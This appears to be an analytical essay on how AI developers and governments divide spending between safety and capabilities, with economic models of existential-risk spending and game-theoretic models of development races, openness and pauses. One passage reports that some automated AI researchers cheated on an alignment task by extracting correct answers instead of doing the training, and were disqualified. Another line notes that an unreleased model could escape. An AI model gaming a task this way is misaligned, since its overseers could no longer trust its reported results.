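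Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers. Forty study how to keep control of very capable AI, 60 work on preventing misuse, and 150 work on getting models to follow instructions and stop inventing facts. The developer could truthfully say that 4 percent of its researchers work on safety if it counts only the first group, 10 percent if it adds the second, and 25 percent if it counts all three.

Stanford HAI's report covers the still wider category of "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and the environmental effects of computing. At the other extreme, one reader of Finke's post argued that none of the companies does any safety work that could prevent a catastrophe, which would make the share zero.

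The right definition of safety spending depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how dangerous AI is should count everything that reduces the danger, since a safeguard protects people just as well if it also attracts customers. But someone who wants to know whether competition leads to too little safety should count only work that customers wouldn't pay for, because money spent on making an assistant follow instructions is little evidence of what a company would sacrifice for safety.

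The narrower count is much harder to make because it requires knowing what a company would have done for profit alone. Safety also doesn't always help sales. Stanford HAI describes recent studies that found that making a model safer can make it less accurate. When that happens, the company has a worse product, but its budget doesn't count that loss as safety spending.

### One company, five shares

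Even with an agreed definition, a single company's safety share can look large or tiny depending on the total it is measured against. Anthropic has released enough figures to illustrate this with a few assumptions. This estimate assumes that Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff is correct, that the company has 3,400 employees, that half of them do research, and that safety researchers use half as much computing per person as other researchers. Safety researchers would then use 3.6 percent of the company's research compute. Doubling the figures for the first half of 2026 gives about $11.9 billion a year for research and internal use, so safety would get about $430 million.

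Anthropic rents most of its computing, so its contracts for future chips and servers are its nearest equivalent to capital spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity.

| Total | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 119 of 1,700 | 7.0% |
| All staff | 119 of 3,400 | 3.5% |
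| Research compute | $430 million of $11.9 billion | 3.6% |
| All compute | $430 million of $17.9 billion | 2.4% |
| Contracts for future compute | $430 million of $103 billion | 0.4% |

The first share is about 17 times the last, although the company and its safety work are the same in every row. The research rows are the most useful for judging how a developer weighs safety against capabilities, because the developer could move those people and chips from one to the other. The share of all staff falls whenever the company hires salespeople, even if its research doesn't change.

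The last row is the most misleading because it compares safety work in 2026 with computing that will arrive over several years, much of which will be used to serve customers. If safety research kept its 3.6 percent share of research compute, it would grow along with the new supply.

### One dollar in 2,000, or in 10,000

Some people cite much larger gaps between safety and capabilities, such as 1 to 2,000 or 1 to 10,000. The origin of these ratios is unclear, and they can't serve as measurements without knowing which spending each side includes. The figures above allow a rough test of whether either ratio could be right.

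OpenAI has committed to roughly $1.4 trillion of spending over eight years, according to a letter Senator Warren sent the company. That averages $175 billion a year. Adding Anthropic's $103 billion gives $278 billion. The low estimate for Western philanthropy and the British institute's budget together come to about $340 million a year. The ratio of safety spending to the developers' spending is about 1 to 820, which excludes the safety work that developers do themselves. Including $430 million for Anthropic's safety work, as in the example above, would bring the ratio to about 1 to 360.

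If safety spending is the same $340 million, a ratio of 1 to 10,000 would require the world to spend $3.4 trillion a year on capabilities, about 12 times what the two companies have committed to spend per year on average. The ratio is almost certainly wrong for safety in any ordinary sense and could hold only for a very narrow category, such as research on controlling superintelligence.

A ratio of 1 to 2,000 would require $680 billion a year in capabilities spending. Adding up the whole industry's data centres might produce that ratio, but only by counting servers that answer customers' questions as capability research and leaving out the developers' own safety teams. Glass.ai's staff count, which uses the same method for both sides, finds about one safety worker for every 28 other employees at the four developers.

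## What share would be justified, and whether competition explains the gap

A small share of AI spending could be the right amount for safety. Households spend much less on smoke alarms than on food, and few people think they have the balance wrong. An economist would call the share right if the last dollar spent on safety did as much good as the last dollar spent on anything else.

Suppose a developer could fund five safety projects at $100 million each, which would prevent expected losses of $900 million, $400 million, $200 million, $80 million and $20 million. If another $100 million of capability research would be worth $150 million, the developer should fund only the first three projects. This holds whether those three take up 1 percent of its budget or 40 percent. The safety share is too small only if the developer leaves out safety projects that are worth more than the same money spent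 on capability research.

To apply this test to AI, someone has to put a value on lowering the chance of a catastrophe.

### Jones's $100,000

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure comes from small risks. If 10,000 people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million to prevent one death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this to AI. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth

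1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is ten or twenty years away, people could spread the cost by paying 5 to 10 percent of their income each year, provided that the money removed the whole risk.

At the same $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Spending $1 billion on safety research is therefore worthwhile for them if it lowers the chance that they all die by at least 1 in 3.4 million.

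Jones, an economist at Stanford, also built a model of how much to spend. In the main version, people give up part of their income for ten years to reduce a one-time risk of extinction, which is 1 percent if they do nothing. Half of that risk will remain whatever they spend. Spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the rest, and spending a second year's GDP removes half of what is then left. After z years' worth of GDP, the risk is

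0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^z.

Nobody has measured how effective such spending is, so the figure of one half is an assumption. Under that assumption, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, or 1.58 years' worth of GDP over ten years. This spending lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other unknowns. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. In another 33 percent it was zero, mainly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

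These results don't fit the calculation that Jones starts from. In the main version, each American gives up about $134,000 over ten years to lower the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $100,000 per percentage point, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The model appears to include only one year of the ten-year cost. Including all ten years has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten.

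| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | Best spending by Jones's formula (share of GDP a year) | Best spending if all ten years count |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With this correction, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4 percent, and the best amount to spend would be zero in most of the simulations. Jones cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, so his conclusion still holds for people who accept those estimates, but not at the 1 percent he uses.

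The correction matters less for current budgets than for a budget of $310 billion. Under Jones's assumption, the first $1 billion removes only about one part in 45,000 of the removable risk, but the best unfunded projects may remove far more. If $1 billion of well-chosen research would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would be worth funding even if the total risk is only 1 percent.

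### What the discussants said

Economists who discussed the paper doubted its inputs more than its logic. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that the deaths and costs were clear in the pandemic, which Jones uses as a comparison, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less obvious what the money would buy. Lashkari also suspects that the surveys of AI researchers are biased, partly by how they frame their questions, and asks whether the extinction of humanity is the same as the sum of everyone's deaths.

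Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in AI safety, but compares his recommendation with US spending on asteroid defence. NASA has shown that it can push an asteroid off course, and Chevalier generously puts the programme's cost over the decade at $3 billion. She guesses that it halved the chance of an asteroid devastating the country, which would save about 4,000 American lives in expectation over ten years. That comes to about $750,000 a life, a tenth of what Jones's method recommends. At that price, $1 billion of AI safety research would have to lower the risk by 1 in 255,000 to be worth funding. But Chevalier's figure is based on what a government paid, which may be less than it should pay.

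### The case for governments, and the call for a third

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year programme of government measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They think it would cost the United States less than $400 billion and lower the chance of a global catastrophe (one that kills at least 5 billion people) by at least 0.1 percentage points.

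Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7 percent a year, as if the whole benefit came after ten years, and still get $646 billion. About 80 percent of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on caring about future generations.

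The 0.1-point figure is a judgement. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the programme, so the argument is more about pandemics than AI. But on the same cautious assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argue that many of the problems in these areas won't go away as models get bigger, and that researchers have done little work on them, so more work may achieve a lot. They also admit that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

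This supports spending more, but it would support a quarter or a half just as well as a third. A third of Anthropic's research compute would cost about $4 billion a year, roughly nine times the $430 million estimated earlier. The real gap would be smaller, because Bengio and Hinton's group also counts work on bias and reliability toward the third.

### Whether the field could use the money

A common reply is that the field couldn't spend such sums well. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* reports that the foundation has pledged $25 billion to life sciences and AI resilience, and that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth. It adds that nobody seems to have a concrete idea of how to use so much money productively.

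One limit on safety spending is the supply of people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of hiring in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships this year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, but the field is short of research managers, senior researchers who can supervise beginners, and grantmakers, of whom there are only a few dozen in the world. If every fellow cost $1 million a year in salary and computing, 2,500 of them would cost $2.5 billion, less than 1 percent of Jones's $310 billion.

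The shortage of senior researchers is a good reason not to multiply safety budgets by a hundred next year, but a weak reason to keep them at current levels. Senior researchers start as beginners, so part of the shortage comes from low spending in the past. If the field doubled its spending every year, it would be spending ten times as much in a little over three years, which would leave time to train supervisors.

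AI that does research could also use money without waiting for people to gain experience. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models can help align themselves. The company had nine copies of its Claude model look for ways a weak AI could train a stronger one without holding it back. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* reports that human researchers closed 23 percent of the performance gap in seven days. The AI researchers closed 97 percent in five days, for $18,000. At that price, $100 million would pay for more than 5,000 such studies.

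*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues for grants of that size, within total spending of $1 billion to $50 billion a year. But the blogger weihaoqu, in *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, notes that the automated researchers' best method brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Some of these AI researchers also cheated, for instance by running code to extract the right answers instead of training the stronger model. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

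Many safety problems also lack a clear score like the performance gap. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes later work in which Claude trained models to do better on several public tests, but it acknowledges that the success of alignment research is very hard to measure. For work that a test can check, the objection about how much money safety research can absorb is therefore much weaker than it was. It still has force where people must decide whether to trust the result.

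### Share and speed

Funding safety research also has a limited effect if developers respond by developing AI faster, as they do in Gan's model when a rule raises the share of compute that every developer devotes to safety.

| Safety share of compute | Chance of catastrophe if developers race | Chance if they settle on a common pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

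Share and speed are different levers because safety knowledge depends on how much researchers learn each month and how many months they have. In the model, half of the ordinary monthly learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Going from 5 percent to 25 therefore multiplies monthly learning by

0.5 + 0.5 × √5 = 1.62.

Doubling the time doubles the knowledge gained, but using five times the safety compute increases the knowledge gained each month by only 62 percent. Under Gan's formulas, the larger safety share would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 46 percent if developers kept to their old speed. But they finish in about 16 months instead of 18, which raises the chance back to 53.6 percent.

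The contrast between 53.6 and 4.1 percent probably overstates the benefit of slowing down in practice, because the common pace involves years of delay. A one-year delay with the ordinary safety share leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47 percent, about the same as the larger share would achieve at the old speed. Gan also assumes, without data, that half of the learning comes simply with time, and this assumption favours delay.

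A government that wanted a larger share for safety without delaying new capabilities could take the compute from customers. Gan (2026) finds in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, that this could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, with every new capability still arriving on schedule. Customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of service. Developers would do more of the extra safety research early, since early knowledge protects against more of the later danger.

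Capability research is the better source of compute for safety when it already uses about 64 percent or more of the total, because cutting it then causes little delay. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of one developer's compute spending in 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers.

Some economists doubt that anyone can separate safety spending from the pace of development in practice. Lashkari notes that most of the measures Bengio and Hinton's group propose would also affect the pace of development. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, thinks the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, and "that ain't happening" because AI is too valuable. Gans's claim that slowing down is the only way is too strong if safety research can make a given model less dangerous, as Gan assumes and some of Anthropic's tests suggest. But if Gans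 is right about the hardest problems, more money wouldn't solve them without more time.

### Explanations that don't need a race

According to Gilson, Jones attributes the haste in AI development to a prisoner's dilemma among developers. In Gan's model, competition causes most of the haste under the main assumptions. But both arguments are about speed, and several other factors could keep the share spent on safety small even for a developer with no rivals.

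The first is that most of the harm would fall on other people. Pathways AI puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion. If a catastrophe cost its owners all of that and they cared about nothing else, they would pay $1 billion for safety only if it lowered the risk by at least 1 in 852. For the American public, 1 in 3.4 million is enough. The public's stake is about 4,000 times as large, whereas sharing the danger among three equal developers only cuts each one's stake to a third of the total. Even a monopoly could therefore spend much less than the public would want. (OpenAI's owners presumably also want to stay alive, but so does everyone else.)

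Developers may also think the risk is low. Shulman and Thornley describe a "winner's curse", in which the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent, five developers estimate it at 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 percent, and each will build only if its estimate is below 5 percent. The developer with the 2 percent estimate will build, even if none of them is racing the others. This may explain some developers' choices, but it is less convincing for Anthropic, whose head of alignment research puts the chance of everyone dying above 10 percent.

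If a shortage of researchers were the main cause of the gap, safety teams would have money and chips they couldn't use. OpenAI's Superalignment team instead lacked compute, because executives routinely turned down its requests. This is only one team, which closed in 2024, but its experience suggests that a developer with willing researchers may still give them too little compute.

Uncertain returns are harder to dismiss as an explanation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that exploratory safety research has the same problem as basic research in other industries. A company pays the whole cost at the start, may find nothing, and can't stop others from using what it does find. It can therefore underinvest because rivals would copy its discoveries, even if it doesn't care about beating them. Economists usually recommend public grants in such cases.

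Companies' publications are consistent with this. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found nine papers on safety evaluations, two on safety by design and none on the safety of AI systems that interact with one another. However, these numbers are small and old, and a race could produce the same pattern, because a company rushing to build its next model would also prefer research that helps with that model.

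### Why governments spend so little

Government spending is a better test of whether competition explains the gap, because public safety research can protect a country without slowing its developers. Even a government determined to win should be willing to fund it. The American testing institute's $10 million a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by just 1 in 340 million. But Chevalier reports that in the 2026 budgets, Congress and the president kept up asteroid spending while cutting spending on AI risk.

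Chevalier suggests that governments may hope to benefit from other countries' research without paying for it. This could explain why the world as a whole spends too little. It does little to justify low spending by the United States, because Shulman and Thornley's programme would be worth its cost even counting only the benefits to Americans alive today. A country would gain by waiting only if it expected another to do the same work soon, and few others are spending much.

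She also thinks voters find it hard to judge small risks, and AI makes this worse because nobody can tell them the odds. Few voters will punish a government for neglecting a danger whose probability experts put anywhere from almost nothing to more than 10 percent. This explanation seems more likely, since it applies equally to cheap and expensive research and doesn't require anyone to act strategically.

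Competition may still play some part, since a government could fear that safety research would lead to demands for rules or draw scarce researchers and chips away from capability work. But rivalry with China can't easily explain why the United States spends a ninth as much on its testing institute as Britain does. Low government spending is the best evidence that competition isn't the whole explanation, though it is weaker evidence about the companies.

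### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different things about when the safety share should change.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Wanting to arrive first | A developer cuts its safety share when a rival gets close and raises it when its lead grows |
| Harm that falls on others | The share stays low even with a comfortable lead, but rises if the developer must pay for the harm it causes |
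| Low estimates of the risk | The share rises after alarming incidents or test results, whatever rivals do |
| Too few researchers | Safety teams leave money and chips unused, and the share rises as AI takes over more research |
| Uncertain returns and copying | Developers fund safety work that improves products but neglect exploratory work until someone else pays |

The most useful data would be each developer's monthly safety share of research compute, alongside the size of its lead. Alarming news can affect both, so a better test would be a sudden change in competition that revealed nothing new about the danger, such as a rival losing access to chips. If the leading developer then gave safety a larger share of its compute, competition had probably been holding that share down. If it instead used the reduced pressure to pursue products and profits, a less competitive industry would slow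 down without spending a larger share on safety.

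## When rivals slow down without being forced, and what they know of each other

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get (both quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Their answers fit a stag hunt, a game in which players hold back if they expect the others to. Rivals in a stag hunt may not need to be forced to slow down, but each has to know something about what the others are doing.

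### A safety threshold that moves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when two firms that care only about profit would voluntarily slow to a safe pace. Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to one (full speed) and change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents what safety researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than full speed. A disaster can end both firms' profits for good, but only while the leader is above the threshold, and the risk can grow with the leader's distance above it. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means keeping level with the threshold.

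A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit in proportion to

e^(αA − βB).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. Each firm's profit then grows by 20 − 10 = 10 percent a year if both race, and by 5 percent if both pace. Suppose also that the firms discount future profits by 30 percent a year, and that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. The table shows each firm's value, in years of current profit, when both start at the threshold.

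| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4.0 | 4.4 | Only racing |
| 7.5% | 4.0 | 3.6 | Either |
| 12.5% | 4.0 | 3.1 | Only pacing |

The boundaries between the three regions are at

(1 − g)(α − β) = 5 percent and (1 − g)α = 10 percent.

When both firms slow from full speed to the safe pace, each gives up 5 percent of growth a year, so slowing together is worthwhile for them only if it avoids a larger risk than that. If it avoids a smaller one, both firms do better by racing and there is no dilemma between them. If the public would lose more than the firms would, better coordination between the firms won't help.

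A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, 10 percent a year, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. Between 5 and 10 percent, each firm therefore matches what it expects the other to do, whether racing or pacing. Above 10 percent, a firm that is ahead would rather keep to the safe pace and let its lead shrink than race against a rival that never slows, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

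In the middle region, being able to see a rival's moves can help both firms avoid a race. Suppose the risk is 7.5 percent and each firm must choose its pace once, permanently. Each firm is worth 4.0 if both keep to the safe pace and 3.6 if both race. If only one races, it is worth 4.4 and its rival is worth 2.7, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But if the rival notices at once and speeds up too, neither firm can stay ahead by racing alone, and the choice is between racing together and pacing together. Both firms can then keep to the safe pace without a treaty, as long as each believes the other will.

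Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries, because the firms give up less by pacing. If the threshold rises at three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries fall to 2.5 and 5 percent, and a risk of 7.5 percent is enough to rule out racing. If it rises at a quarter of full speed, the boundaries rise to 7.5 and 15 percent. Patience also helps when the danger grows with distance, since patient firms give more weight to risks later in a race. Fiercer rivalry can help too. If a rival's progress set a firm back by 15 percent a year instead of 10, racing together would bring little growth, and the lower boundary would fall to 2.5 percent.

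Firms can also lose the chance to pace. Those already above the threshold have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With a risk of 7.5 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if it takes less than about ten months. In this example, two firms that had raced beyond the threshold for longer than that would keep racing, although both would have been better off never starting.

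A leader that slows down expecting its rival to do the same may lose little if the rival doesn't. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, converted to the profit figures above, a firm with a year's lead slows to the safe pace while its rival catches up and then keeps racing. The leader loses about 1.5 percent of its value. The loss is small because the risk in that example is almost high enough to justify slowing down regardless of what the rival does.

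The model's weak point is its threshold, which both firms know exactly and neither can move by spending more on safety. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their AI systems are, so one might think it was pacing while the other thought it was racing.

### Progress that rivals can't see

Developers have models that outsiders haven't seen. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress stays hidden, and brings neither profit nor danger, until the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but the first firm keeps its lead.

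Firms can keep pacing in the middle region only if the lag is short enough. In the example above, with a risk of 7.5 percent a year, the lag must be less than about two years and eight months. If the risk is 5.5 percent, just above the lower boundary, the limit is about five months. Anthropic kept its first Mythos model from most customers for about four months, though it didn't hide the model's existence. Above the upper boundary the lag makes no difference, because racing isn't attractive even when nobody can see it.

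These limits are probably too generous. A developer can use a hidden model to speed up its own research, so its secret lead may grow faster than the formula allows. An unreleased model could also escape or be stolen, creating danger before anyone outside knew about the progress. Both possibilities make it more valuable for rivals to see internal models early, for instance through outside evaluators.

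A firm may also be slow to notice that its rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and a rival learns of it only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to any harm its rival causes. With the profit figures used above and a risk of 25 percent a year, if the delay averages more than two and a half years, both firms can keep racing forever because neither gains by stopping first, even though both would rather stop together.

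Getting news about a rival faster doesn't always help, though. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be reckless and never stop. Each firm can either stop at an agreed moment without proof that the other has stopped, or keep going until it sees proof. The faster the news travels, the safer it is to wait for proof, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the technology is so dangerous that, if the unit of time is a year, a race ends in disaster after one year on average. Each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, two reasonable firms can stop together, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they race to disaster. If it takes less than seven months, a firm can stop first, since a reasonable rival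 will soon see it and follow.

Those numbers are extreme, and real developers, unlike these firms, could pause for a month and then resume. But the example is a reason not to assume that a little more monitoring always makes things a little safer. Better monitoring may lead firms to wait for each other without being good enough to make either go first.

### Far apart or close together

Each rival can also learn how capable the other is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that this calms them if they are far apart in capability and alarms them if they are close.

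Their model adds luck to the 2013 one by Armstrong and colleagues, in which competitors give up safety for a higher score and the highest score always wins. With luck, a competitor whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−md)),

where m is what they call decisiveness. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time, and if m is 50, it wins more than 99 percent of the time. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety buys a larger chance of winning.

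The simplest case is one where the higher score always wins. When the two states can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is the gap between them divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead. When each knows only its own capability, the leader's safety level is its capability divided by 1 plus the enmity, however strong the rival really is. With an enmity of 0.9 and a leader whose capability is 1, the chance of disaster is:

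| Rival's capability | Each can see the other's capability | Each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 47% |

Whether openness is safer on average depends on which pairs of rivals are likely and how much luck matters. If each state's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3, openness raises the average chance of disaster from 13 percent to 27 percent. Secrecy is safer there because a strong state usually expects to win without taking risks, but will cut corners if it can see that its rival is equally strong. When luck plays a larger part, states gain less by cutting corners, and openness becomes safer. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this happens at m = 6.

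They think decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required, and the United States soon put enormous resources into building one. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capabilities would be safest early on and more dangerous near the end, when governments are most anxious to know how far their rivals have got.

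The other historical cases give the theory only modest support. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was far behind and hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the boast only frightened the Americans, and that real evidence of a large Soviet lead might have discouraged them. But the Soviet Union gave public evidence of a lead when it launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and the Americans hurried then too. According to the theory, they did so because they were close behind. They did launch a satellite four months later, but they couldn't have been sure they were that close when they decided to speed up.

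South Africa is a better example of how secrecy can prevent a race. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without provoking its rivals into building their own. But secrecy can also encourage a race. Albert Einstein came to regret the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, and said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

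### When a laggard gambles

In the table above, a laggard that is far behind gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a race in which the laggard may gamble instead. Two states slowly learn about a dangerous technology. At any time, each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Even the state that is behind has some chance of winning outright if it deploys what it has, and a disaster caused by either state harms both.

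A simplified calculation shows when a laggard should gamble. Suppose the leader will win if the laggard waits. If the laggard deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise it loses as before. Let e be the harm of losing as a fraction of the harm of a disaster. The laggard does better by gambling if

e(w + d) > d.

If the chance of a disaster is 11 percent and the laggard's chance of winning is 19 percent, it gambles when losing is more than 37 percent as bad as a disaster. If its chance of winning is only 4 percent, it gambles when losing is more than 73 percent as bad. So a laggard is dangerous if it is hostile and its technology is fairly capable, but it waits if it is too far behind or doesn't much mind losing.

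Catching up can make the hostile laggard safer, because with more knowledge it can deploy an equally powerful system that it understands better. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the risk of each attempt falls from 11 percent to 1 percent. The leader also has less reason to hurry, since it might otherwise deploy early to end the race before its rival gambles and causes a disaster. When hostility is only moderate, catching up has the opposite effect, because the laggard waits while it is behind and starts taking risks once it draws level.

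Unlike the losers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a laggard in this model suffers if its gamble ends in disaster, so it needs a much stronger dislike of losing before it will gamble.

In the same model, safety research can raise the overall chance of a disaster. In an example with fairly low hostility, both states deploy their most powerful versions whenever the risk of doing so is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent the laggard holds back, and above 20 percent the leader does too. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 could make a disaster more likely, because both states would stop holding back. Large improvements are still worthwhile, and so are small ones once both states are taking the greatest risks they can.

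This is compatible with the finding that faster safety progress encourages pacing, because the two models are about different kinds of progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research raises the speed at which firms can develop without any risk, so they give up less by holding back. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it makes a reckless deployment less likely to go wrong, so firms have less reason to avoid one. Most real safety research probably does some of each.

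### What rivals should be able to see

Transparency has different effects in the models mainly because they differ on whether competitors can respond to what they learn. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose their safety levels once, at the same time. They can use information about a rival's strength to judge how much risk they need to take to win, but not to reward restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm can watch its rival and speed up if the rival cheats, so information keeps both at the safe pace.

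AI development is closer to the second case, since developers release models every few months and can change their plans in between. They can also already see much of each other's strength, because outsiders can test released models and know that the best American and Chinese ones are close. So openness about capabilities has probably done much of the harm that Emery-Xu and colleagues would predict. Rivals know much less about unreleased models and about whether a competitor that promises to slow down has done so. More openness about these would mostly help them trust each other.

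A look inside a rival's laboratory could start a sprint if it revealed that the rival was much closer to a decisive advance than anyone had thought. And if rivals learn of a slowdown only after many months, they may all wait for someone else to slow down first. Both dangers are smaller if competitors start sharing information well before the most dangerous stage and share it quickly.

A developer can let others verify how capable its model is without giving them the means to build it. Stafford and colleagues warn that if states can no longer keep secrets, a laggard that was too weak to gamble may become strong enough to try. In Gan's earlier model, full and immediate publication would end the contest, but leaks and thefts are partial, so they are more likely to produce the capable but frustrated laggard that Stafford and colleagues fear.

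### Whether a large lead makes a race safer

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic model, a large lead removes the danger because only the winner can cause a disaster and a state far behind has little chance of winning. They also try a version where the loser's work can cause a disaster. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own care, so both are less careful. If states don't know their own capabilities, the loser accounts for half of the danger, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, the states choose half as much safety as in the basic model.

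That version fits AI better. In it, a lead is still useful because it gives the leader time, but it won't make the laggard careful.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a leader could stop before a follower caught up. The follower in this model starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A follower that is equally far behind but has as much compute as the leader relies more on its own research and catches up in 4.4 months. The share of progress from copying follows from Gan's assumptions and was not measured, but the comparison suggests that a lead's length in months is a poor guide to how long a leader can stop before it is caught. The follower's compute matters too, and the United States has far more compute than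 China.

A leader can also waste this time. In Gan's model, if the follower keeps racing, some of the rules that make the leader's own AI safer raise the total risk. They slow the leader most towards the end, which lets the follower catch up when both have their most dangerous systems. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader, which makes this especially dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, by contrast, the leader can safely wait because the follower will also slow down once it catches up. Roussel and colleagues found that a leader may pause even when it expects the laggard to keep racing, but that pause protects the world only from the leader's own AI.

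This bears on whether Washington should lengthen its lead by keeping advanced chips from China. Suppose export controls cut a laggard's chance of winning by a gamble from 19 percent to 9, while the risk of disaster stays at 11 percent. The laggard would then gamble only if it thought losing was more than 55 percent as bad as a disaster, up from 37 percent without the controls. But the controls may also convince the laggard that the leader means to dominate it. If that raised the harm it expected from losing from 30 percent of a disaster to 60, it would gamble when it would otherwise have waited. The American lead in models is only months, so China looks more like a capable laggard than a hopeless one, and its fear of losing may matter as much as its supply of chips. Stafford and colleagues likewise caution against trying to manage the gap between great powers, and think it may be more effective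 to reduce the hostility between them.

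## Common rules, verification and reassurance

If a law makes every developer wait three months before using a new model, none of them loses its place by waiting. As long as everyone obeys it, such a rule ends the race to be first, which a promise by one company can't do. But other causes of haste need other remedies: developers doubt each other's promises, much of the danger falls on other people, and governments fear what a rival state would do with a lead.

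### A speed limit for developers

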